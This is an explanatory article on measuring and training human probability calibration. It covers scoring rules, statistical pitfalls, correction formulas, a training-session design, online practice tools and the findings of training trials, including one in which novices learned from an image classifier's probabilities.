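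Real novices can do worse than Dana. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), 300 people with no medical training judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. In the first phase, they classified just under 70% of the cells correctly, but their calibration loss was about 0.064 and their resolution about 0.055. Half of the cells were cancerous, so uncertainty was 0.25. That implies a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

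Murphy's formula is exact only when every answer in a group has the same stated confidence. If judges type numbers like 73% and 78%, the organiser has to group similar ones, and the results depend on where the boundaries fall. Hegeman and colleagues used five groups of equal width. People like to type round numbers, which can fall on a boundary, so the researchers did the calculation twice, with boundary values in the higher group and then in the lower one, and averaged the results.

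### How a test can mislead

Small groups are the most common problem. Among 50 answers with a true accuracy near 80%, luck typically moves the share of right answers by about 6 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50)). For Dana's 20 answers at 60%, it is about 11 points, so her exact match is weak evidence that she is calibrated at that level. Her 10-point gap at 80% isn't convincing evidence of overconfidence either, because a perfectly calibrated judge would get 21 or fewer out of 30 right about 13% of the time.

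The gap at 100% is real, because a calibrated judge is never wrong when she says she is 100% sure. Its size is less clear, because her true accuracy at that level could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Estimating that accuracy to within 5 points either way would take about 250 answers given at 100%. The estimate of her overall overconfidence, 13 points, is more reliable, with a standard error of about 4 points. Hegeman and colleagues note that measuring one person's miscalibration often takes 100 answers or more.

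Expected calibration error also tends to be too high in small samples, because gaps in either direction add to it. A perfectly calibrated judge who said 80%, 70% and 60% in groups the size of Dana's would still average an expected calibration error of about 6 points. With ten groups of ten answers, and about 75% right in each, the average would be about 11 points. Luck inflates resolution too. If Dana's confidence were unrelated to whether she was right, her resolution would still average about 0.004, so her 0.006 is only weak evidence that she can tell her better answers from her worse ones.

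More questions reduce these problems, but they don't help if the answer key is wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 99% of two-way questions and says so, but 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. The test will score her as right only about 94% of the time. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), adding questions generally doesn't remove this kind of bias, and a majority vote among several error-prone experts may not either.

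The choice of questions can also make a judge look miscalibrated. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, begins by asking which city has more people: Denver or Phoenix, San Jose or Seattle, Indianapolis or Columbus. The answers are Phoenix, San Jose and Columbus. A quiz made up of questions with such surprising answers would make almost anyone look overconfident, even someone whose hunches about city sizes are usually sound. Drawing questions at random from a set defined in advance avoids this problem.

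#### The hard–easy effect

Choosing questions at random doesn't remove the hard–easy effect, the tendency to be more overconfident on harder questions. Dorst listed all 190 pairs of the 20 largest US cities and gave each of 200 Americans 20 pairs at random. He called a question easy if more than 75% of the answers to it were right, and hard if fewer were.

| Questions | Average confidence | Answers right |
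|---|---|---|
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |

The same people would look badly overconfident or somewhat underconfident, depending on which half of the questions an organiser used. A judge tested on a hard quiz in January and an easy one in June may seem to have improved only because the questions were easier.

Sorting the questions by results also creates some of this effect. In the extreme case, a set of only wrong answers has 0% accuracy, so any confidence looks excessive. To avoid this, an organiser can use one group of people to identify the hard questions and a different group to measure calibration.

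### Can a rational judge look overconfident?

Dorst argues that even a perfectly rational judge can look overconfident, meaning surer than the evidence justifies, in calibration tests. These tests compare confidence with the truth, which can differ from what the evidence supports. For example, someone who learned geography from an outdated textbook may be wrong about most cities even though her beliefs are reasonable given what she read.

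He accepts that the two usually go together. If all we know about some answers is that a rational judge gave each one 80%, we should expect about 80% to be right. Finding that only 60% were right is therefore evidence that she was too confident. But this reasoning can fail once we know something she couldn't have known, such as her total for the whole test. A low total may be partly due to harder questions, which she could have noticed and allowed for, but it is probably also partly due to bad luck or misleading evidence, which she had no way to detect.

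Dorst simulated a judge who predicts coin tosses. Each coin has its own chance of landing heads, between 50% and 100%. The judge knows this chance, always predicts heads, and states the chance as her confidence. Across all the simulated tests, she was perfectly calibrated. But in tests where only 60% of her predictions came true, her average confidence was 72.7%, and in tests where 90% came true, it was 77%. She showed a hard–easy effect even though she made no errors of judgement. Dorst concludes that researchers should compare people with a simulated rational judge, not with perfect calibration.

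His own data are the best evidence against this. His participants' accuracy rose less steeply with their confidence than the simulated judge's did, and he concedes that, if the model is right, they fell well short of perfect rationality. The simulation fit much better when he added random errors to the judge's confidence, but the errors had to be large, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Someone who errs that much may be rational on average, but her individual confidence ratings are a poor guide to what her evidence supports.

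Even that version hardly ever produced totals as low as the real ones. Only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had 51.5% or fewer of the answers right, and the real figure for the hard questions was lower still, at 45.2%. A third version, in which a person's evidence can be misleading about a whole subject, made such low totals more likely and also fitted well. But Dorst thought to apply it only after seeing the results, and he says readers should give it less weight for that reason. When a model can be adjusted this freely, a good fit is weak evidence that people are rational.

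In any case, the argument explains little of Dana's overconfidence. In the coin simulation, a perfectly calibrated judge who got 73% right would have been about 75% confident on average, whereas Dana averaged 86%.

Whether a judge reasoned badly or had misleading evidence also matters little to someone who has to act on her numbers, because her 90% is unreliable either way. Dorst himself calls calibration scores "a great guide to how wrong your past judgments were". His simulation implies that a terrible result on one hard test is probably due in part to bad luck, so a correction based only on that test is likely to be too large.

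### Correcting confidence with a formula

The usual correction works with log-odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. The log-odds of 50% are zero, and those of lower probabilities are negative. The linear-in-log-odds model is

log-odds of the corrected probability = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β.

The slope, α, corrects probabilities that are too extreme or too close to 50%. A slope below 1 pulls them towards 50%, and a slope above 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. The shift, β, moves all of them up or down to correct a habit of overestimating or underestimating the chance of an event. When α = 1 and β = 0, the probabilities stay the same.

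The two rain forecasters mentioned earlier need different corrections. For the one whose 90% meant 70% and whose 10% meant 30%, the model gives an exact correction with α = 0.39 and β = 0, so a later forecast of 80% becomes 63%. For her colleague, whose 90% meant 70% and whose 30% meant 10%, the correction is α = 1 and β = −1.35, so a forecast of 50% becomes 21%.

The novices in Hegeman and colleagues' experiment started with an average slope of about 0.28 and only a small shift. With that slope and no shift, a stated 90% should be read as about 65%.

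The organiser estimates α and β for a real judge by finding the values that make her past results most likely. Guthrie and Franck show that this is a form of logistic regression, which any statistics program can run, and *BRcal* (2024) describes an R package for it.

#### Correcting Dana's answers

Dana's record can't go straight into the model, because 100% has infinite log-odds. Suppose the form had a limit of 99% and she typed 99% wherever she would have said 100%. Since she picks an answer before stating her confidence, it makes sense to fix β at zero, so that a pure guess stays at 50%. The best-fitting slope is then 0.33. The log-odds of 99% are 4.60, and 0.33 × 4.60 is 1.52, so the formula corrects her 99% to 1 / (1 + e^−1.52), or 82%.

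There is also a simpler correction, which moves every answer the same fraction of the way towards 50%. In Manifold's *Why does Metaculus calculate their overconfidence score like this?*, a user of that prediction site suggests, with some hesitation, that this is the idea behind the overconfidence score Metaculus shows its forecasters. If p is the stated probability, the corrected one is

p − (p − 0.5) × adjustment,

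where the adjustment is whatever would have given the forecaster's past answers the lowest Brier score. For Dana's original record it is 0.38.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Log-odds correction | Simpler correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or 100% | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| 80% | 70% | 61% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 53% | 56% |
| Brier score after correction | | 0.194 | 0.191 |

Either correction removes most of her calibration loss. The simpler one does slightly better here and also works for answers of 100%, but one invented record doesn't show that it is better in general. If β were allowed to vary, the log-odds correction would give 80%, 68% and 63%, which are closer to her results, but it would also turn a pure guess of 50% into 61%.

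These scores also make the correction look more effective than it is, because they come from the same answers used to fit it. An organiser should fit the formula on one set of questions and check it on another. If the record is short, it is safer to apply only part of the correction.

### What a correction can't do

Rescaling with a positive slope doesn't make a judge better at discrimination, because it leaves her answers in the same order of confidence. Guthrie and Franck applied the log-odds correction to forecasts by FiveThirtyEight, a statistics website, for all 868 regular-season games of the 2020–21 National Hockey League season. The forecasts gave home teams between a 26% and a 78% chance of winning. They were slightly underconfident, and the correction stretched them to between 18% and 84%. Guthrie and Franck also simulated an ignorant forecaster by drawing random numbers from a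 similar range. The correction squeezed those to between 51% and 56%, close to the 53% of games that home teams won. The corrected random forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated but still useless for picking winners.

A correction can also go wrong when the questions change. One fitted to the hard questions in Dorst's experiment would lower people's confidence on the easy ones, where it was already too low. A correction may also stop working if the judge finds out about it. Once she knows that the organiser treats her 90% as 70%, she may start typing 99% to compensate. The organiser needs to refit the formula after any calibration training, or it will correct an error that she no longer makes.

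Correcting each judge's probabilities can reduce false alarms but increase missed cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Participants gave the probability that a blood cell was cancerous. One image in three had a known answer, and the researchers used these images to fit a correction for each person. In one version, 20% of the cells were cancerous, both among the known images and among the rest. Before correction, participants missed between 35% and 40% of the cancerous cells, meaning they gave them a probability below 50%. After correction, the share missed rose to about 60%, while false alarms fell from between 10% and 15% to about 3%.

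When only one cell in five is cancerous, someone who can't tell the cells apart very well should seldom put the chance of cancer above 50%, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the corrected probabilities. A hospital that wants to catch most cancers should use a lower threshold.

But the problem remained when Epping and colleagues averaged nine people's corrected answers for each image. In one example, about three-quarters of the cells with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. If nine people each have an independent reason to suspect cancer, their combined evidence can justify more confidence than any of them should have alone, and a simple average ignores this. When the researchers applied a second correction to the averages, misses fell to about 9%, false alarms stayed around 3%, and expected calibration error was the lowest of all the methods they tried. Anyone who combines judges'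 answers should therefore check and correct the combined probability, even after correcting each person's.

The log-odds correction doesn't work for a judge who says 100% every time, because any positive slope leaves 100% unchanged. If he gets 73 answers out of 100 right, the simpler correction can turn every 100% into 73%, which lowers his Brier score from 0.27 to 0.197. That is a fair estimate of his accuracy, but it is the same for every answer. He may have felt much surer of some answers than others, but he never reported the difference, and no formula can recover it. He has to start using the rest of the scale, which may take a clearer explanation, a different incentive or calibration training.

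## How to run calibration training

Calibration training and correction by formula both use a record of the judge's answers sorted by confidence, but in training the judge makes the correction herself. She takes a test, sees where her confidence is off, practises adjusting it and takes another test. A half-day session has time for about 300 two-way questions, roughly the number needed to measure one person's calibration before and after training.

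| Step | Two-way questions | Why that many |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline test | 100 | Fewer would measure one person too poorly |
| Explanation of the scale | 5 with known odds | Enough to catch anyone who has misread it |
| First practice | 50, in two blocks | With the baseline, about 25 answers at each of six confidence levels |
| Chart and correction | None | |
| Techniques | 10, answered slowly | Each takes a minute or two |
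| Second practice | 50, in two blocks | Time to get used to the correction |
| Retest | 100 new ones | As precise as the baseline |

These numbers come from arithmetic, not from a trial of different session lengths. For comparison, Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* describes a three-to-four-hour online course sold by the consultancy Hubbard Decision Research. Trainees watch six video modules and take six tests, with 100 two-way questions and 100 that ask for a range.

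### The baseline test and the scale

The baseline questions should be a random sample from a large pool that includes easy ones, and the trainee shouldn't see any answers until she has finished. With 100 questions, luck typically moves her measured overconfidence by about 4 percentage points. With 20 questions, it moves by about 10 points, which is too much for judging one person but acceptable for a group average. Kelly and Mandel used 20 questions of each kind to test 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after the Hubbard course.

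The course uses 20-question tests to judge individuals. A trainee is told she isn't yet calibrated if the number of right answers her confidence implies differs by more than two from the number she got. Suppose she is right 75% of the time. If she always says 75%, she will still fail about 19% of the time by chance. If she always says 85%, which is ten points too high, she will pass about 61% of the time.

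The comparison still explains the scale well, because it turns percentages into numbers of mistakes. A judge who says 80% on 20 questions should expect four mistakes. Ten answers at 90% should include about one mistake, and so should a hundred answers at 99%. A few questions with known odds, such as draws from an urn, then show whether the judge has understood. A judge who gets them wrong needs more explanation before practising.

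### Practice, the chart and the correction

During practice, the trainee sees the right answer immediately after each question. After each block of 25, she sees her average confidence and the share of questions she got right. Olli, who describes about 500 practice questions in *Takeaways from calibration training*, felt that getting each answer immediately was crucial. This is one person's impression, and Martin and Mandel (2025) found no gain from immediate feedback in two experiments, reported in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*.

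They also note that successful methods usually involve intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. So it seems wise to have someone review the results with the trainee, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did after every 200 questions in a 1980 training study.

The chart for this conversation plots the share of correct answers against stated confidence. A calibrated trainee's points lie near the diagonal, and an overconfident trainee's points fall below it. The chart should label each point with the number of answers it represents, so that nobody worries about a bad result from only six questions.

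The trainer then gives a specific correction, such as "When you say 90%, you're right about 70% of the time." The trainer should ideally wait for at least 20 answers at that level, because a calibrated judge would get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time, but 14 or fewer out of 20 only about 1% of the time. Even if a judge gets 14 out of 20 right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. She might therefore start with a smaller correction, saying 80% when she feels 90% sure, and see how that goes in the second practice.

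The trainer should also point out the levels where the trainee's confidence is already about right, so that she doesn't lower it at every level. Muir (2019), in *How to make better predictions*, suggests that beginners reduce their gut feeling of confidence by 5–15%, because most are overconfident. This is reasonable advice for someone whose baseline test shows overconfidence, but it would make an underconfident trainee's calibration worse.

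### A betting wheel and reasons for being wrong

The Hubbard course teaches two techniques for checking a stated confidence. One is the equivalent bet test, a hypothetical version of the bets that can set a judge's pay. The trainee asks whether she would rather win $1,000 if her answer is right, or spin a wheel that gives her a chance of winning $1,000 equal to her stated confidence. She lowers her confidence if she prefers the wheel and raises it if she prefers to bet on her answer, until she has no preference.

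For a range, she keeps the confidence fixed and moves the ends. Suppose she wants a range with a 90% chance of containing the year Shakespeare was born. She compares a bet that he was born after the lower end with a wheel that wins 95% of the time, and moves that end earlier if she prefers the wheel. She then tests the upper end the same way. According to the course, most people prefer the wheel but don't widen their ranges enough. The course therefore tells them to start with an absurdly wide range and narrow it.

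The test helps a trainee put a number on her feeling of confidence, but she still needs the chart to see whether that feeling is accurate. If she sincerely feels 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time, she will still be indifferent between the bets at 90%.

The other technique is the premortem, which the course takes from the psychologist Gary Klein. The trainee assumes that her answer is wrong, explains how that could have happened, and then revises her confidence. For example, if she thinks Denver has more people than Phoenix, she might realise that she has simply heard more about Denver. Metaculus' *Prediction Resources*, a page of advice for forecasters, also recommends listing reasons why a forecast might be wrong.

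In a premortem, people look only for reasons to be less confident, and much of the Hubbard course also encourages lower confidence. The course's tables show slight and extreme overconfidence, but only slight underconfidence. Kelly and Mandel found that the analysts became less confident on both kinds of question. This helped with their ranges, which had been too narrow, but worsened their existing underconfidence on the two-way questions.

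Trainers should therefore use the baseline result to choose each trainee's exercise. An underconfident trainee could list reasons why her answer is probably right, although Kelly and Mandel didn't test this.

### The retest

The retest needs new questions, because people remember answers they have just seen. The new questions must be as hard as the old ones, or the hard–easy effect will look like a result of the training. Kelly and Mandel chose two sets of questions about city populations on which an earlier group had scored 69.2% and 68.6%. Even so, their analysts got 80% of the two-way questions right before the course and 76% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. If their confidence had stayed the same, that drop would have made them look four points more overconfident.

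An organiser with several trainees can avoid this problem by giving half of them set A first and the other half set B first. Any difference in difficulty then cancels out in the group average.

With 100 questions in each test, luck typically shifts the measured change in one person's overconfidence by about 6 points, so a trainee who seems to have improved by 5 points may not have improved at all. Luck shifts the average change across 25 trainees by only about 1 point.

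Most of the analysts took their retest within five days of finishing the course, and half within about a day. An organiser who needs the effect to last should hold back another set of questions to retest people a few months later.

### The Metaculus tutorial

Metaculus, the forecasting website, used to offer a free tutorial that many people recommended to beginners. According to its front page, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI*, the tutorial's three lessons teach people the site's system and make them better predictors. The wiki of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, describes the lessons as an introduction to forecasting, probability distributions and how to act under uncertainty. Lesson one covers the basics of forecasting and using the site. Lessons two and three provide more experience with the interface and, in the wiki's words, a "(small) amount of calibration practice".

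Neither description mentions a baseline test, a retest, the number of questions or the kind of feedback people get. The tutorial therefore seems to have been an introduction to Metaculus with some calibration exercises, rather than the kind of training course described above.

According to a notice on the front page, the tutorial uses Metaculus Points, which the site replaced with Baseline and Peer scores in November 2023. The notice still recommends completing the lessons because the new scores also reward predicting early and reporting your true beliefs. Only the advice about true beliefs is relevant to calibration.

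A high total under the old system wasn't a sign of good calibration either. The site's announcement, *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores*, lists among the old points' most appealing properties that people earned more by sharing more accurate predictions. A forecaster who answered many questions could therefore outscore a better-calibrated one who answered fewer. Anyone who learned the old points also has to learn a new scale. On yes/no questions, Metaculus reports an average Baseline score of 13 and a median of 17; the maximum is 99.9.

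The tutorial may no longer be available, so planning a session around it would be risky. Alignment Forum's *Calibration*, a list of exercises last updated in April 2025, marks the link to it as dead. A copy of the front page was still online that September, in a separate part of the site for forecasts about AI. In June 2026, Metaculus' guide for beginners explained how to enter a probability and advised against gaming the scores, but had no calibration exercise.

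Nobody seems to have published a study of whether it worked. The closest thing to a user's account comes from the EA Forum wiki, whose editors thought that people who already knew the basics would find lesson one over-explained and the other two more useful.

### Calibrate Your Judgment

Calibrate Your Judgment offers much more practice. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for it, and Muehlhauser (2018) announced it in *New web app for calibration training*. It is free, but users have to sign in so it can keep their records.

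Its questions cover trivia, simple arithmetic, politics and judging correlations from scatter plots. Greenberg, its lead developer, explains that users either give a range or pick an answer and state their confidence in it. The answer may be true or false, an option from a list, or a word or number that they type in. On some questions, such as guessing how a fact-checker rated a politician's statement, users can choose two options and state how likely it is that one of them is right. Users see a score after each answer and can look up their average over time and a chart of confidence against accuracy.

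The app therefore covers the practice and the chart, but an organiser would have to add the tests and the conversation about the results. She should also check that the app still works, because Open Philanthropy said in June 2024 that it was no longer maintaining it and that users might encounter bugs.

Metaculus calls the web app "perhaps the most useful free online calibration training currently available", but the wording closely follows Muehlhauser's own announcement, so it carries less weight as an endorsement. In comments on the EA Forum post *New web app for calibration training*, one user ranked it among the most valuable four hours of rationality training, but complained that a fair number of questions were vague or lacked context. Another had to give very wide ranges because most questions were outside their field.

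### The Good Judgment module

The Good Judgment Project, which won the US government's forecasting tournament, trained some of its volunteers in a different way. Chang, Chen and colleagues describe the training in *Developing expert political judgment*. It took less than an hour and concentrated on how to work out a forecast:

- start from how often similar events have happened
- average independent estimates
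- use statistical models where they exist, and historical trends with caution
- revise a forecast by as much as new evidence justifies
- watch for common biases.

The training also covered the difference between calibration and resolution. By the third year, the project had added short quizzes and advice on politics, such as considering the key players and the influence of international institutions. It called the result CHAMPS KNOW, after the initials of its guidelines. The "S" first stood for selecting the right questions to answer, and later for selecting the right amount of effort for each question.

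The module contained little repetitive practice because the tournament provided it. Volunteers had 100 to 150 questions to choose from each year and could see their Brier scores and rank. Trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6–11% better than those of untrained volunteers. However, *Grading your own predictions* describes a 2025 reanalysis of the first two years, in which the benefit shrank, disappeared or sometimes reversed.

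A better Brier score can also come from knowing more about the question, so even a real benefit wouldn't prove that the volunteers became better calibrated. The module's advice suits people who have days to research a forecast. Someone who has to pick between two answers in a minute has little time to consider historical trends and will probably get more from the kind of practice the app provides.

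### How training goes wrong

#### Saying 70% to everything

A trainee can become perfectly calibrated by giving every answer the same confidence, as Ann did in the opening example. Suppose Carol, who also got 70 answers right but was overconfident, learns to say 70% every time. Her overconfidence disappears and her Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.21, but she no longer separates her stronger answers from her weaker ones. If she had instead learned to say 90% where she used to say 100%, and 50% where she used to say 80%, she would be just as well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.17.

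A trainer can spot this in the retest by comparing Carol's average confidence on right answers with her average on wrong ones. She started with a gap of about 10 points. Saying 70% to everything would reduce it to zero, while saying 90% for some answers and 50% for others would raise it to 19. Praising only the match between confidence and accuracy encourages this problem, so trainees should see the gap too.

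A milder version is to fall back on one number whenever a question is hard. Olli gave ten everyday events a probability of two-thirds, and only three happened. A calibrated judge would do that badly about 2% of the time, though Olli found the pattern by looking back through the results, which makes a fluke more likely. For many of the ten, Olli couldn't model the situation and had gone with a gut feeling. If a trainee uses one number unusually often in a retest, it is worth asking what she was thinking when she used it.

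#### Practising only on trivia

Better calibration on trivia may not carry over to trainees' jobs. Olli felt less well calibrated after each change of subject, until getting some practice and feedback on the new one. Kelly and Mandel found that the analysts who improved most at estimating ranges were no more likely than others to improve on two-choice questions, even though both tests were about city populations.

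Forecasters are also prone to expecting events to happen more often than they do, an error that two-way trivia can't reveal. Olli made this error when practising on past forecasting questions.

To check whether the training carries over to the trainees' own work, the organiser can take half of the questions in both tests from that work and score them separately. If overconfidence falls only on the trivia questions, the training hasn't carried over. With 50 work questions in each test, chance shifts the measured change in one person's overconfidence by about 9 points, so this comparison is more reliable for a group.

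Closed cases from the organisation's files make good practice material, as long as the trainees don't know the outcomes. Forecasters can also practise on questions that have already resolved. *Calibration Practice* explains how to do this on Metaculus with the outcomes hidden, and the website *Quantified Intuitions* has an app for it.

#### Too little practice above 90%

Most practice questions are too hard for anyone to be 95% or 99% sure of the answer, and when trainees are that sure, they rarely see a mistake they could learn from. A trainee who is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right, and one who is right 99% of the time has about an 82% chance, so you can't tell them apart from a perfect record on 20 answers. Over 100 answers, the first trainee would make five mistakes on average and the second would make one, which is usually enough to distinguish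 them.

Trainees can be underconfident or overconfident when they are nearly certain. Olli once gave only a 90% chance that there was still peanut butter at home, despite having eaten some a couple of days earlier and not remembering finishing it. In a retest, underconfidence shows up as a large group of 90% answers that are nearly all right, and overconfidence as several mistakes among the 99% answers. A retest with hardly any answers above 90% can't reveal either problem.

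The remedy is an extra block of about 100 easy questions, including some about the trainee's own work that she is sure she can answer. A few should have surprising answers, but only about as many as she would meet in practice. If the trainer fills the block with trick questions, the trainee will learn to distrust things she knows.

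## What trials of calibration training have found

Calibration training often reduces overconfidence, but there is little evidence that it teaches people which of their answers to doubt. In most of the trials that checked, people became less sure of all their answers. This helps on hard questions, where people tend to be overconfident, but can do harm on easy ones. Giving people only the right answers, or a score for each answer, has worked much less consistently.

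### Instruction with personal feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people make 200 judgements in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback every time. The trainees' calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same result. About a third of the trainees already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

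This is encouraging for anyone who can spare only half a day for training. But the gain is relative to people's own earlier results, and they had also answered 200 questions by the second session, so practice may explain some of it.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, used a comparison group. They showed 84 undergraduates with little knowledge of art 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard to place and half easy. For each slide, the students stated the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as Medieval and Renaissance. All of them had just heard a short talk on calibration. The researchers then split them at random into three groups for 45 minutes:

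- 29 students each saw a chart of their own calibration and got a few minutes of personal advice
- 30 had a lesson in art history
- 25 did an unrelated task.

Everyone then judged 100 new slides. The table shows each group's results before and after.

| | Chart and advice | Art lesson | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: overconfidence (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Hard slides: resolution | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
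| Hard slides: answers right | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Easy slides: overconfidence (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Easy slides: resolution | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |
| Easy slides: answers right | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |

On the hard slides, overconfidence fell by about 8 points among students who got the chart and advice, and by 2 points among students who got neither. That difference was barely statistically significant. On the easy slides, the drops were 6 and 3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Resolution improved no more with the chart than without it.

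The art lesson had the opposite effect. Students got many more of the hard slides right and separated the periods better, but on the easy slides their confidence grew more than their accuracy, and their overconfidence nearly tripled. Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and discrimination are separate skills that need separate training. They describe a similar result from a 1992 study of football forecasts, in which feedback on calibration reduced overconfidence but feedback on discrimination improved nothing.

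After the chart, the students' average Brier score on the hard slides was 0.259, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. After the art lesson, it was 0.233.

#### The forecasting tournament

The largest test of instruction comes from the Good Judgment Project. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned its volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive either an hour of training at the start or none. The training warned them against overconfidence and included a quiz in which they stated their confidence and then learned how accurate they were.

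| | Average confidence | Forecasts right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and training combined with teamwork brought it below one point. About two-thirds of the gain from training came from lower confidence and the rest from slightly better accuracy. The effect of training is statistically reliable for people working alone, but not for teams when analyzed separately.

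These volunteers were much better calibrated to begin with than Stone and Opel's students on the hard slides, so training had less to correct. Training also failed to correct their worst error, a drop in accuracy among the most confident forecasts, which appeared in all four groups. Across the tournament, outcomes that forecasters called certain happened only 84% of the time, while those they rated 95% likely happened 90% of the time.

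A smaller analysis of the same project, Motahhar and Gruca's *How does training reduce miscalibration?*, found a weaker benefit. It examined the initial forecasts of 307 first-year volunteers, 137 of whom had received the training. The untrained volunteers' forecasts were too extreme, with a log-odds slope of 0.54, where 1 is ideal. The trained volunteers' slope was about 1.2, but this estimate is so uncertain that Motahhar and Gruca call the benefit marginal. The volunteers also overestimated how likely events were. In the fitted model, an event that an untrained volunteer rated 50% likely had about a 24% chance of happening, and training had no clear effect on this error.

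#### Intelligence analysts and football forecasters

Kelly and Mandel tested their 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after the Hubbard course, without a comparison group. The published averages and test statistics imply that the analysts' 90% ranges contained the truth roughly 40% of the time before the course and 75% after it. On the two-way questions, their underconfidence grew from about 10 points to about 14. Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but the final figure is this low because underconfidence on the two-way questions offset the overconfidence that remained on the ranges.

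Kelly and Mandel point out that the course would have looked highly effective if they had asked only for ranges, and harmful if they had asked only two-way questions. They had expected overconfidence on both tasks, and included both only because the course did.

Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2024), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, studied 153 business students who made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training, which took less than 30 minutes, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores.

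The researchers reached this result by comparing students matched on measured characteristics. Matching can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as student effort. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, which seems fair.

Stone and colleagues studied automated training in 2023. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* lists their work among programmes that combine instruction with personal feedback and argues that such programmes are hard to offer on a large scale.

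### Scores and right answers alone

Martin and Mandel tested feedback without a trainer on far more people than most of these studies, with 610 in one experiment and 871 in another. Participants chose the more populous of two urban areas and stated their confidence. One group was a control. A second group learned whether they were right after each question and their percentage correct after each block. A third received the same feedback, plus a score for each answer under Greenberg's Practical rule and, after each block, their overall overconfidence or underconfidence.

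Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People who scored higher on a measure of actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view, were better calibrated overall, but they didn't improve any more than the others.

Outcome feedback has worked in some other experiments. Stone and Opel describe one from 1987 in which people tried five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then saw the right answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who didn't were overconfident. But in a 1997 experiment with a vocabulary test, seeing the right answers made people more overconfident. Stone and Opel suggest that people who saw the answers in the 1987 experiment were unpleasantly surprised by their results, while those in the 1997 experiment thought they were doing better than they had expected.

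Studies by Baranski and Petrusic fit this explanation. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites their 1994 work as evidence that outcome feedback doesn't improve calibration. But according to Stone and Opel, the pair found in 1997 that outcome feedback helped on a difficult task and not on an easy one. Kelly and Mandel list several more studies in which it helped, including one from 2012 in which adding performance feedback didn't help further.

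Years of feedback outside the laboratory don't reliably cure overconfidence either. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players with an average of almost 19 years' experience. Every rated game updates a player's rating, yet on average the players put their own ability 89 points above their rating. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a player who believes that should expect to score about 62% against opponents with the same rating, instead of the 50% the rating implies. The players were judging their ability, so the survey didn't directly measure the calibration of stated probabilities. But Moore and colleagues found much the same in the forecasting tournament, where volunteers with two or three years' experience were about as well calibrated as those with one, even though they had seen their Brier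 scores all along.

### Learning from an AI's probabilities

The 300 novices who judged white blood cells had no trainer and no chart. They first judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and, after each one, saw the prediction of an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged 180 cells on their own for a possible $4 bonus.

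Three groups of 100 people each saw the same classifier's predictions in a different form. One group saw its original probabilities, which were much too close to 50% for such an accurate model. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy and were therefore close to 0 or 100% for most cells. The last saw only whether it classified each cell as cancerous.

Only the cautious display helped. Calibration loss fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw it and hardly changed in the other two groups. The log-odds slope for the cautious-display group rose from 0.29 to 0.55. If we ignore a small shift, a stated 90% in this group corresponded to about 65% before the display and about 77% afterwards, so these people were still much too sure.

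The researchers think the novices picked up the classifier's general level of certainty. People who are already too sure learn nothing useful from watching a classifier that nearly always reports high certainty, even if that certainty is justified. By the same logic, the cautious display would probably worsen an underconfident novice's calibration. The researchers also warn against secretly altering a model's probabilities to teach people. They want the accurate probabilities to remain available and any altered version to be clearly labeled.

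### Did people learn which answers to doubt?

Suppose a judge learns to lower every confidence she states by 15 points. On a hard test where she used to say 85% and get 70% right, she now says 70% and is calibrated. On an easy test where she used to say 85% and get 90% right, she also now says 70%, so her underconfidence has grown from 5 points to 20. If she had learned which answers to doubt, she would have lowered her confidence on the hard questions and kept it the same on the easy ones.

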